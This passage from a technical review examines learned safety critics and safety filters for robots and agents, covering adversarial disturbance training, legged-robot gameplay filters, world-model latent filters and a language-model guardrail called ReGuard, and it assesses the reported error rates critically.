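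Each sample is also weighted by 1/(|V(s)| + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. This concentrates training on states near the boundary, where V(s) is close to zero. But the weight uses the current estimate of V(s), so a state from which failure is unavoidable gets little weight if the critic wrongly assigns it a large positive value. The paper's theory includes a worst-case disturbance, whereas the target uses the recorded next state, so the critic accounts only for disturbances that occurred during the drives.

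Training used a fixed γ of 0.99 and 8 million batches of 4,096, or about 7,400 passes over the data. The learned unsafe region grew ahead of the obstacle at higher speeds and tilted with the car's heading, as expected. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the region's boundary with an exact solution, so their plots do not give an error rate.

They then used the critic as a safety cost for training a steering policy in simulation. Over ten random seeds, none of the three variants collided. The policy with the learned value reached the target beyond the obstacle in every run. A variant with the learned value but a simpler rule for weighting the cost reached it in 90% of runs, and one that used only the present margin reached it in 70%. The simulation is evidence that the critic helps the policy recover after the swerve, but it doesn't show that the critic helps prevent collisions.

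In a test on a slippery track at about 15 metres per second, the policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 for a planner with a tracking controller. The policy's peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 11.3 for the planner. Its lowest learned safety value was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for the planner, but this difference is weak evidence because both values are close to zero and come from the critic under test.

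### Finding faults

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The critic gives almost no negative values | The code uses 0 as the next value after a failure | Print the targets of the last transitions before several crashes |
| Warnings come only one or two steps before failure | The failure margin is too shallow, or γ is too low | Put recorded margins into the detection-horizon formula |
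| Safe states at the end of long runs have values near 0 | The code treats time limits as failures | Compare the number of terminal flags with the number of failures |
| A crash is followed by a high next value | The simulator returned the first state of the next run | Compare g(s′) with the margin just before the crash |
| Values fall below the lowest possible margin | Fitting errors grow through bootstrapping | Clip the next values and see whether the drift stops |
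| Values are far above the lowest margins in rollouts | The maximum over actions picks overestimates | Compare the two critics at the chosen actions |
| Accuracy near failures declines late in training | New data has replaced the crashes in the buffer | Track the share of failures in the buffer |
| Rollouts fail from states with high values | The actor misses safe actions, or the critic overrates unsafe ones | Replace the actor with a search over sampled actions and repeat the rollouts |
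| An offline critic labels avoidable crashes as doomed | Safe actions are rare in the data | Raise the expectile weight and see which labels change |

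## Training the critic against an adversary

A backup that averages over disturbances gives little weight to a rare but fatal gust of wind. Adversarial training adds a second player, the adversary, which chooses the disturbance and learns to make the controller fail. They play a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The controller tries to raise the lowest safety margin of the run, and the adversary tries to lower it. At each step the adversary can choose any disturbance within a fixed bound, such as a push of up to 50 newtons in any direction.

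The value of this game satisfies the undiscounted worst-case backup given earlier, which is known as the Isaacs equation. The discounted version mixes in the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(s′) }.

Suppose a wet road can reduce the car's maximum braking at the level crossing from 8 to 6 m/s². The car's stopping distance then increases from v²/16 to v²/12 metres. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the line, its safety value falls from +5 to about −3.3.

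### Who moves first

In this backup, the controller chooses its control first, and the adversary then picks the worst disturbance for that control. This order can change the value of the game. Suppose a robot dodges left or right while an opponent throws a ball left or right, and the margin is −1 after a hit and 1 after a miss. If the opponent sees the dodge before throwing, the ball always hits, and the value is −1. If the robot sees the throw first, it always escapes, and the value is 1. If neither sees the other's choice, both do best to choose at random, and the ball hits half the time.

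Letting the disturbance move second never raises the value, so a controller that is safe in this order is safe in the others. The assumption is conservative for wind, which does not react to motor commands. But model errors can depend on the command, for example when a motor delivers less torque than the controller requests. On the wet road the order makes no difference, because the worst case is the same however hard the car brakes.

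The backup is still a contraction with the added minimum over disturbances. If two value estimates differ by at most D at every state, then for any fixed control, their minimums over the disturbance also differ by at most D. The rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged. Exact discounted values are still too high for pure safety and too low for the reach-avoid backup of Hsu and colleagues.

The critic now needs three inputs, Q(s, u, d), for the state, the control and the disturbance. Code should first take the minimum over disturbances for each control, then the maximum over controls. The reverse order solves a different game, in which the robot sees the disturbance before choosing its control.

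### A defender that chases instead of blocking

Hsu and colleagues (2021) also trained a critic for a game between two identical cars that move at constant speed and control only their steering. The attacker wins if it reaches a disc of radius 0.5 without leaving a larger disc of radius 1 and without letting the defender come within 0.25. The six state variables are the position coordinates and heading of each car. The network outputs a table with one value for each pair of steering commands.

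The first test compared the critic's predictions with rollouts in which both cars followed their learned policies. Counting an attacker win as a success, the false-success rate was 23.3% and the false-failure rate was 6.7% over 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) starting states. These rates show only how well the critic predicts the outcome when both cars use their learned policies.

A second test kept the attacker's policy but replaced the defender's with fixed sequences of commands. Hsu and colleagues divided 50 time steps into ten intervals, with one of three commands in each, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. If the defender's best sequence left the match undecided, they searched again from where that sequence ended. They sampled 500 states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, and in 33% of them some sequence beat the attacker. Among states from which the attacker had lost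 to the learned defender, it escaped every sequence in only 1.2%, and by a small margin.

In one example, the learned defender drove straight at the attacker and lost, while the search found a win by blocking the way to the target. The defender had picked the lowest value in its table, so the error was in the values. The search also exposed weaknesses in the attacker. Some odd manoeuvres led to positions that were rare in training, where the attacker's network was inaccurate and a better attacker might still have won. The 33% therefore includes mistakes by both players. Every losing sequence is still a real failure for this attacker, though, and a finer search could only find more.

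### Infinite-horizon games with a cautious critic

*Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studies reach-avoid games without a time limit. The disturbance uses a *non-anticipative strategy*, which can react to past and present controls but not to future ones. The paper uses the sign-preserving reach-avoid backup, with a minimum over disturbances inside the maximum over controls. Setting l to −1 everywhere reduces this to a pure safety backup, and setting g to 1 everywhere reduces it to a pure reach backup.

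Small errors can make failures look like successes under this backup. Li and colleagues therefore borrow a penalty from conservative Q-learning, a method that pushes value estimates down. If each backup subtracts a constant λ, the fixed point lies between V − λ/(1 − γ) and V − λ. Every state that counts as successful under this fixed point is then truly successful.

The penalty adds up over time, however. Suppose the target margin is very low until the system reaches the target, where the margin is 1. With γ = 0.99, the exact penalised solution is positive, indicating success, up to 68 steps before arrival for λ = 0.01, but only 17 steps before for λ = 0.05.

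In a test with six state variables, one cart had to reach a target area while keeping a distance of at least 2 from two other carts on fixed courses. The disturbance could be up to half as strong as the control. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 trials from each learned set:

| Penalty λ | Successful runs | Size of the learned set, relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 99.7% |
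| 0.05 | 91.3% | 82.5% |

The sets shrank much less than expected from the step counts above, so training had probably not reached the penalised fixed point. The networks also trained for different lengths of time, which may explain part of the improvement. In the pure safety version, the system stayed safe for 600 steps from 79.2% of the states labelled safe. These tests used the learned disturbance as the opponent, and a stronger opponent could only lower the success rates.

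### ISAACS: two actors and one critic

With continuous controls and disturbances, a table no longer works, and each player needs an actor network. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a controller, a disturbance and a shared critic using soft actor-critic. In the 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues, it is the only deep reinforcement learning method listed with an adversarial disturbance. The training works as follows:

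1. Train the controller without any disturbance. Then freeze it and train a disturbance actor to defeat it.
2. At the start of each episode, draw an opponent from a store of past disturbance actors, favouring those that win most often. Run the current controller against it and record each transition, including the disturbance.
3. Move the critic Q(s, u, d) towards (1 − γ) g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q(s′, u′, d′) }, where the current actors supply u′ and d′.
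4. Update the disturbance actor to lower Q. After every few of these updates, update the controller once to raise Q.
5. At intervals, add the current actors to the stores, play every controller against every disturbance, and drop the weakest from each store once it is full.

The target uses the margin at s′ instead of s, so Q is the value of the state the move leads to. A crash therefore puts a negative margin directly into the target. Updating the disturbance more often keeps it close to the best reply to the current controller, as the order of play requires. Training against stored past opponents makes the controller less likely to overfit to the latest one.

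The disturbance actor sees only the state, but in the game the equation describes, the disturbance also sees the control. This makes no difference if the controller always does the same thing in a given state, because the actor can learn what to expect. But the controller acts partly at random during training, and in the dodging game an opponent that sees only the state would hit a randomly dodging robot just half the time.

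Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, which had to avoid boxes on a straight road. This system is small enough that they could compute the true worst-case disturbance with a grid solver, using about 91 million cells. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. Against that disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states where the best controller stays safe.

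The learned opponent was also too weak. Of the states from which the controller failed against the true worst case, 12% looked safe in rollouts against the learned disturbance. Random disturbances were an even worse substitute, and controllers trained with them lost safety quickly as the disturbance bound grew. With five independent disturbance inputs, a uniform random draw falls in the worst tenth of every range only once in 100,000 tries on average.

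### A shield that does not trust the opponent

ISAACS uses the learned controller, but not the learned disturbance, for its runtime guarantee. Before each action of the task policy, the shield simulates that action followed by H steps of the safety controller, without any disturbance. It then computes a tube around this path that contains every path the car could take under a disturbance within the bound, while a feedback controller steers it back towards the plan. If the tube stays out of the failure set and the feedback stays within the control limits, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the car follows the last plan that passed the check.

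Hsu and colleagues prove that any plan passing the shield's check keeps the system safe for H + 1 steps under every disturbance within the bound. To guarantee safety for longer, either another check must succeed or the tube must end in a region that some known controller can keep the system inside forever.

Four shields were compared under the true worst-case disturbance, starting from 395 states where the learned controller could stay safe but the task policy alone would fail.

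| What the shield checks | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Whether the critic's value is positive | 94% |
| Whether the critic's value is above 0.05 | 100% |
| One rollout against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| The tube of all possible paths, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The threshold of 0.05 did as well as the tube and intervened about as often. But the threshold has to be tuned by hand, which is difficult when the designer cannot compute the worst case to test against.

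### Why the players can go round in circles

Ordinary training improves the controller against a fixed environment, but in a game each player's improvement changes the other's problem. Suppose the controller adjusts a number x to raise J = xy, while the disturbance adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If y is positive, the controller raises x. Once x is positive, the disturbance lowers y until it is negative, and the controller then lowers x. If the players take turns making gradient steps with the same small step size, they circle the solution forever, and if they update at the same time, they spiral away from it.

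Some of these spirals stop if the disturbance learns faster than the controller. For example, if J = x² + 2xy + y²/2, the disturbance's best reply to any x is y = −2x. This gives J = −x², so the controller should choose x = 0. With equal learning rates, the players spiral away from this solution. They converge to it if the disturbance learns more than twice as fast as the controller and the steps are small. A faster disturbance would not help with J = xy, because that function has no curvature in y and so no definite best reply.

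*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a faster disturbance and treats the critic as a third player. The three play a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses while anticipating the followers' replies. The critic leads, the controller follows, and the disturbance moves last. An ordinary critic update treats the controller and disturbance as fixed, but the MAGICS update also accounts for how they would respond to a new critic, which requires second derivatives. With soft actor-critic, the full gradient takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and an approximation reduces this to 1.8 times.

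Wang and colleagues prove that training converges with probability 1 to a local equilibrium, under several assumptions:

- Training starts close enough to a strict equilibrium, where the second derivatives confirm that each player's choice is locally optimal given the replies to it.
- The objectives are smooth, and their gradients do not change too abruptly.
- The sampling noise averages to zero.
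- The learning rates fall at suitable speeds, and the critic's becomes negligible next to the actors'.
- The disturbance learns faster than the controller by more than some finite factor, which depends on second derivatives at the unknown equilibrium.

ReLU networks violate at least two of these assumptions. They are not smooth, and scaling up the weights into a unit while scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so no equilibrium is strict. The theorem also allows a poor equilibrium in which the disturbance has learned only one attack. The theorem gives a reason to expect less oscillation, but it does not show that the critic's signs are right.

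Implementations should use the paper's loss function, which matches the ISAACS target, rather than its printed discounted equation. The printed equation caps the value at (1 − γ) g(s), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so no state could keep a positive value.

In a pendulum game, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of matches against its own opponent and 67.4% against an opponent from a version without the new critic gradient. A baseline with equal learning rates won about 60% and 58% against the same opponents. MAGICS therefore produced the stronger controller, but it lost more often to the other version's opponent than to its own, which is a good reason to test a controller against opponents from other training runs. The version that only gave the disturbance a faster learning rate won about 36% to 41% of its matches, less than the baseline, so the faster rate did not help by itself.

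Wang and colleagues also trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons. When a person then tugged the real robot for 25 seconds, it stayed up through peaks above 120 newtons, while a robot with an ISAACS policy fell under a weaker pull. The pulls were not identical, so this is only rough evidence for the ranking.

### Gameplay filters on walking robots

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied a reach-avoid version of ISAACS to four-legged robots with 36 state variables. The target is a stable stance that a simple controller can hold indefinitely. At runtime, the filter simulates one step of the task policy followed by the learned safety controller, all under the learned adversarial disturbance. It lets the task policy proceed only if the simulated robot reaches the stance within a time limit without falling.

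This single rollout replaces the tube of possible paths. It needs little enough computation to run in a full physics simulation on the robot, but unlike the tube, it doesn't cover every disturbance.

Policies trained only to avoid failure, without the stable stance as a target, overreacted and flipped the real robot over before anyone had pulled it. In simulation, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter when its lookahead was short, presumably because a robot that is tipping over has not yet fallen. With the stance as a target, the filter prevented all falls at every lookahead tested.

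The training disturbance was a force of up to 50 newtons on the body. The hardware tests used stronger pulls and irregular terrain, which was not modelled in training.

| Robot and controller | Runs without a fall under pulls | Separate pulls withstood | Runs without a fall on irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit S40, gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Spirit S40, filter using the critic's value | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
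| Spirit S40, no filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Go2, gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | – | – |
| Go2, manufacturer's walking controller | 7 of 10 | – | – |
| Go2, no filter | 0 of 10 | – | – |

With the gameplay filter, every fall involved a pull above the 50-newton bound. The weakest such pull was 52.7 newtons on the S40 and 104.4 newtons on the Go2. The terrain result is encouraging, but the design gives no reason to expect it to hold in general.

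Simpler controllers also did well. The manufacturer's controller nearly matched the filter on the Go2. On the S40, the fixed stance withstood more force than the learned safety controller (140 to 174 newtons, depending on direction, versus 100 to 150). A controller trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not repeat identical conditions in the physical trials, which therefore support only rough comparisons.

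### Opponents that react to the command

A filter that adjusts commands, instead of switching to a safety controller, sends commands that the safety controller would never produce. This is a problem because the disturbance actor has learned to attack only that controller. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore give the disturbance actor the command as well as the state, then train it further against controllers from many checkpoints and random seeds.

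Their filter picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

min over disturbances of Q(s, u, d) ≥ β(V(s)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the safety value may fall by at most a tenth per step. The learned disturbance supplies the minimum. If the values are exact and undiscounted, Oh and colleagues prove that such a command always exists in the safe set and keeps the system there. For networks, they prove only a local result. If no small change to the weights of the learned disturbance makes it more harmful, a command that satisfies the condition against it also does so against all opponents with nearby weights.

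In simulation, a Go2 under pushes of up to 50 newtons stayed safe in all 50 runs with this filter, compared with 38% of runs with a filter that switches to a safety controller and 16% with no filter. But the same network that the new filter uses to predict attacks also generated the pushes, so the test didn't include attacks that differed from the filter's predictions. Even for these pushes, 50 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A smaller test on a pendulum was more demanding, because Oh and colleagues numerically computed the worst disturbance for each filter. All 20 runs with the new filter stayed safe, but computing the worst disturbance is practical only for small systems.

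Two papers from September 2026 extend this work. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses MAGICS to train safety filters for contests between two robots, with 62 observation variables and 12 action variables. *Winning a Won Game* trains a Go2 robot to jump across a 25-centimetre gap and stay safe after landing, against a learned opponent that applies up to 30 newtons of force in simulation. A plain reach-avoid filter often got the robot across but left it vulnerable during the landing. The paper's filter had a significantly higher success rate.

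### What safety against a learned opponent guarantees

For a fixed controller and starting state, let V_learned be the lowest margin in a run against the learned opponent, V_worst the lowest margin that any disturbance within the bound can force, and V_real the lowest margin under the disturbance that actually occurs. V_worst is never higher than V_learned and may be lower, so a safe run against the learned opponent does not prove safety against the worst case. It proves safety under the real disturbance only if V_learned is at most V_real, meaning that the learned opponent is at least as harmful as the real disturbance.

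A weak controller fails in more rollouts, so the filter intervenes more than it has to. A weak opponent produces false successes, because the controller survives rollouts that it would have lost to a stronger opponent. A useful check is to freeze the controller and train several new opponents against it from different random seeds. If any of them wins, that proves the controller is vulnerable, but if none does, that is only weak evidence that the controller is safe.

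Training against even a perfect opponent protects only against the disturbances in the model. Suppose the level-crossing car starts braking 33.3 metres before the line, the distance it needs to stop from 20 metres per second on a wet road. If ice reduces its braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres and crosses the line. Allowing for ice in training would prevent this, but the car would then have to brake earlier on every road. Similarly, an opponent that only pushes the robot does not prepare the controller for a faulty sensor or a delayed command.

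## Measured accuracy of trained critics

The discount, the network, the training data and the policy can each give a safety value the wrong sign. Some experiments measure their combined effect by comparing the critic's safe and unsafe labels with an exact solution, which assumes the best possible controller, or with rollouts of the learned policy. Others count violations in use, which depend on the task policy, the threshold for intervening and the physical robot as well as the critic.

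### What the percentages count

Exact solutions are usually available only for small systems. Rollouts need only a simulator, but they cannot separate the critic's errors from the policy's. For example, full braking might still stop the car before the level crossing, but the learned policy brakes too late. If the critic labels that state safe, the rollout shows a false success, although the critic is right about the best controller. If the critic labels it unsafe, the rollout matches the label, and the test detects neither the critic's error nor the policy's.

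The same errors can also give very different error rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose a test covers 1,000 states, 100 of them doomed, and the critic's only errors are labelling 20 doomed states safe. Those 20 states are 2% of all states, 2.2% of the states labelled safe and 20% of the doomed states. The last figure is usually the most useful, because adding easy safe states to the test does not lower it.

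Most states on an evenly spaced grid are far from the boundary of the safe set and easy to label. A filter that intervenes at the last moment lets the system approach the boundary repeatedly, so hard states come up more often than in a test on such a grid.

A violation rate measured with the critic in use means little without two other figures, the same system's violation rate when it runs without the critic and the share of runs that finish the task. The completion rate matters because a robot can avoid spills by never moving.

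### A simple car and a lunar lander

The 2019 experiments by Fisac and colleagues included systems with up to 18 state dimensions, too many to check on a grid. Hsu and colleagues published error rates for their reach-avoid critics in 2021. Their first system was a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to reach a small disc without leaving a larger one of radius 1. One version of the car had a turning circle 1.2 across. The other had a lower turning rate and a turning circle 1.5 across. After 400,000 updates, the critic for the first car had a false-success rate of 6.6% and a false-failure rate of 5.1%. For the second car, the rates were 7.9% and 2.5%.

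These rates come from comparing the critic's sign with rollouts of the learned policy, not with the analytic solution that exists for this car. The paper does not define the denominator of the percentages. Exact discounted values would give no false successes on this task, so the discount cannot have caused them.

In a further test, states were labeled by simulating the learned policy instead of using the critic. This reduced false successes to zero by construction and left false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. Because the labels came from the simulated runs themselves, these remaining errors are presumably states from which the analytic solution succeeds but the learned policy does not.

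The lunar lander, a standard test environment, has six state variables and four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The safety margin was the distance from the lander's centre to the ground or the nearest screen edge. After 5 million updates, the false-success rate was 20% and the false-failure rate 4%.

Hsu and colleagues had no ground truth for the lander, so some of the false successes may be states from which a better policy would have landed safely. The learned values changed sensibly with speed. For example, sideways motion widened the region of predicted failure next to obstacles. This checks the shape of the value function but doesn't give an error rate.

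### From camera images to a bag of sweets

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a reachability-based critic on a robot that navigates real buildings by camera. One policy pursues the task, and a backup policy steers away from obstacles whenever the critic's value crosses a threshold. Between simulation and reality, the robot trains in a stage called Lab, which is more realistic than the first simulator, and the critic blocks unsafe actions while the robot explores.

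The tests covered ten real indoor spaces. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* also uses PAC-Bayes theory to extend results from a sample of environments to unseen ones, giving lower bounds of 70% to 90% on expected performance and safety. These bounds apply to the trained policies and do not measure how often the critic's sign is right. A lower bound of 70% also allows many failures.

Distances to obstacles do not help with a failure such as spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore trains the critic inside a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns the safety margin from these labels. Its loss is positive whenever a safe image scores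 below some δ or a failed one scores above −δ. Scores beyond these limits do not reduce the loss further, so the margin separates the two classes but does not measure a distance.

The critic then learns from the 2019 backup on imagined runs, each starting from a real recorded image. In the first experiment, these runs last only 25 steps to keep the predictions close to the training data.

The car in that experiment had to avoid a disc and had three state variables, so the exact answer could be computed on a grid. The latent critic took an image and the car's heading as input, and a second critic took the true state. The table gives shares of all states.

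| Critic's input | Safe, labelled safe | Doomed, labelled safe | Safe, labelled doomed | Doomed, labelled doomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% |
| Image and heading | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% |

The image critic missed about 1.4% of the doomed states, while the critic given the true state missed about 5%. The image critic also rejected more safe states (2.7% against 1.0%). These results do not show that images are a better input than the true state, because shifting either critic's threshold would lower one error rate and raise the other.

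The paper reports F1 scores of 0.984 for images and 0.987 for the true state. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + number of errors), where TP is the number of safe states labelled safe. A critic that labelled every state safe would score 0.88 here, so the reported scores are less impressive than they seem.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the policies from 250 states where the exact controller stays safe. The image-based policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of these states, and the policy given the true state did so from 246. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the critic classified failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

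In a hardware test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The filter then safeguarded two imitation-learned policies, with 15 runs for each combination. The weak policy was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the open bag by the wrong end.

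| Task policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The improvement for the weak policy is hard to attribute to chance, and three of the four remaining spills involved only one sweet. The strong policy's result shows that the filter did not hinder it, but one spill in 15 runs is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 28%. The counts also exclude runs in which the robot missed the bag, so they do not show whether the filter caused more misses.

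The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the model wrongly predicted how they would move.

### When the world model is wrong

A critic trained in imagination can perfectly match imagined rollouts and still fail on the real robot. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this with UNISafe, which trains several prediction networks and treats states where their predictions disagree as failures. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets users change the constraint without retraining, by giving the critic an image of the forbidden situation as an extra input.

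Measuring disagreement between networks can miss an error they share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks still made similar predictions, and the car hit the obstacle. ACoFi, which adjusts the filter's threshold when the critic's value exceeds its training target, also failed because the critic and its target came from the same wrong model and so were consistent with each other.

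Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next real image. Recent prediction errors set a radius, and the safety filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. On a slippery road, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In their hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A run counted in a filter's favor if the filter prevented a recorded failure or left a recorded success intact. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the new filter and UNISafe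 still did well. When images were delayed by ten steps, or about 0.7 seconds, the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a separate simulation with changed conditions, where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. But it often stalled and left the task unfinished. The hardware test could not show this problem because it replayed recorded motions, which do not change in response to the filter.

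The paper also proves an upper bound on the fraction of time steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, the bound is 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. It therefore adds little to the experimental evidence for the method.

### How much an encoder throws away

An encoder can also discard information that the critic needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the effect of discarding it. The paper uses classifiers with a braking backup instead of a discounted critic, but the same limit applies to both, since no function of the latent state can separate two situations with the same latent state.

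In their test, a ball rolls through a maze in which a block appears at a random place. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches something during the action or the braking that follows. For each encoder, they divide latent states and actions into cells and measure the *overlap*, the share of safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard.

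They then train an ordinary classifier on each latent state and set its threshold so that it accepts about 2% of hazards. Fixing this error rate makes the other one comparable across classifiers. The earlier comparison between images and true states did not fix an error rate.

| Training of the encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
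| Prediction and safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Safety labels only | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepts 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block (last column). Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The first filter's output was the same for both scenes in every pair.

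When a planner chose the actions, the ball reached its goal in 72% of runs without a filter, and in 39%, 32% and 72% of runs with the three filters, in the order of the table. With a filter, the share of runs that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to between 1% and 3%.

Giving the classifier the full state did not guarantee a better filter. The same kind of classifier rejected 25.9% of safe actions when given exact positions and speeds, more than with the best encoder. How easily a network can learn from its input seems to matter as much as what the input contains.

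### Guardrails for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains safety critics for agents that act through text. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. Blocking does not help an agent that is steering towards an obstacle, so the paper's guardrail, ReGuard, also learns what to do instead.

ReGuard is a Llama 3.2 language model with 1 billion parameters, and its scores for possible next tokens serve as action values. The backup uses γ = 0.99 at the end of a message and γ = 1 between tokens within it, because only a finished message changes the world. Such training usually keeps the text fluent by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. Pandya and colleagues omit this penalty because it would shift the values, and their sign would lose its meaning. They instead restrict the choice to tokens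 to which the original model assigns high probability.

In the driving task, the agent reads a description of a car's surroundings and answers a multiple-choice question about steering. The safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and the target margin is positive once the car is far enough along the road. The reference is a second critic that has the same objective but can access the true state.

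| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes close to the reference, but its gap to the prompted models may no longer hold, because those models date from 2024 and 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared.

ReGuard's accuracy as a monitor depends heavily on how it is measured. Against the labels of the reference critic, it has an F1 score of 0.99. But when Pandya and colleagues let proposed actions go ahead and then had ReGuard try to keep the car safe, they found that it had flagged only 56% of the actions that ended in failure; the other 44% were false successes. They explain that the critic overestimates how well its own recovery policy works. The second measure is the relevant one for a guardrail that must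 act on its own warnings.

One baseline was a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, an existing guardrail model, trained to recognise actions that cause failure at the next step. It had the lowest failure rate of all when it could stop the simulation, an option a real car does not have. Giving it a recovery policy hardly raised the share of safe arrivals, because its warnings came too late.

In the shopping task, the agent can remove up to five items before checkout and must keep the total within $50. The margin is the budget minus the cart total. Taken literally, this margin marks any cart that starts over budget as a failure, because a safety value covers the current state as well as future ones. Success in the test depends only on the final total, so a margin that matched the test would apply only at checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the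 original small model with five, but a difference of two carts is too small to establish an improvement.

In a third task, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. When the guardrail gave advice only at moments it judged dangerous, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so these results mainly measure how well it persuaded the driver.

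### Does the error grow with the dimension?

| System | State variables | Compared with | Wrongly labelled safe or successful | Wrongly labelled unsafe or unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, high turning rate | 3 | rollouts | 6.6%, base undefined | 5.1%, base undefined |
| Car, low turning rate | 3 | rollouts | 7.9%, base undefined | 2.5%, base undefined |
| Lunar lander | 6 | rollouts | 20%, base undefined | 4%, base undefined |
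| Car, critic sees the true state | 3 | grid | 5.0% of doomed states | 1.0% of safe states |
| Car, critic sees images | 3 | grid | 1.4% of doomed states | 2.7% of safe states |
| Car, critic reads text | 3 | rollouts | 44% of actions that led to failure | 1% of actions that stayed safe |

In the 2021 paper, false successes roughly tripled when the number of state variables rose from three to six, even though the six-variable lander trained for over 12 times as many updates. The dynamics and margins also changed, so dimension alone may not explain the increase.

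The three 2025 critics in the table are all for a car with three state variables, yet their rates of missed failures range from 1.4% to 44%. Chen and colleagues' critics for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom missed at most 6.5% of failing states when trained on many future steps. The input, the training targets and the choice of test states seem to matter at least as much as the number of variables. Higher dimension has a clearer effect on testing, because an exact solution is no longer available for comparison.

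Few of these figures include a measure of variation between training runs. Hsu and colleagues averaged the car's rollout outcomes over 50 trained models. Mootz and colleagues trained their best encoder three times and the other two once each. Nakamura and colleagues report single figures, as do Pandya and colleagues, so a difference of a few percentage points between two critics may only reflect chance variation between training runs.

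### Comparisons with summed costs

A fair test of the safety backup against a sum of costs would change only the backup, but the point-particle comparison from 2021 also changed the discount. Nakamura and colleagues came closer to a fair test in a simulated task where a robot arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them.

They compared their filter with SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues' critic, which estimates a discounted probability of failure. Both critics used the same world model, failure classifier and actor-critic algorithm, and were used to filter the same task policy. That policy was trained on a reward that penalized fallen blocks, after a search over the weights. They ran each combination from 50 starting positions.

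| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
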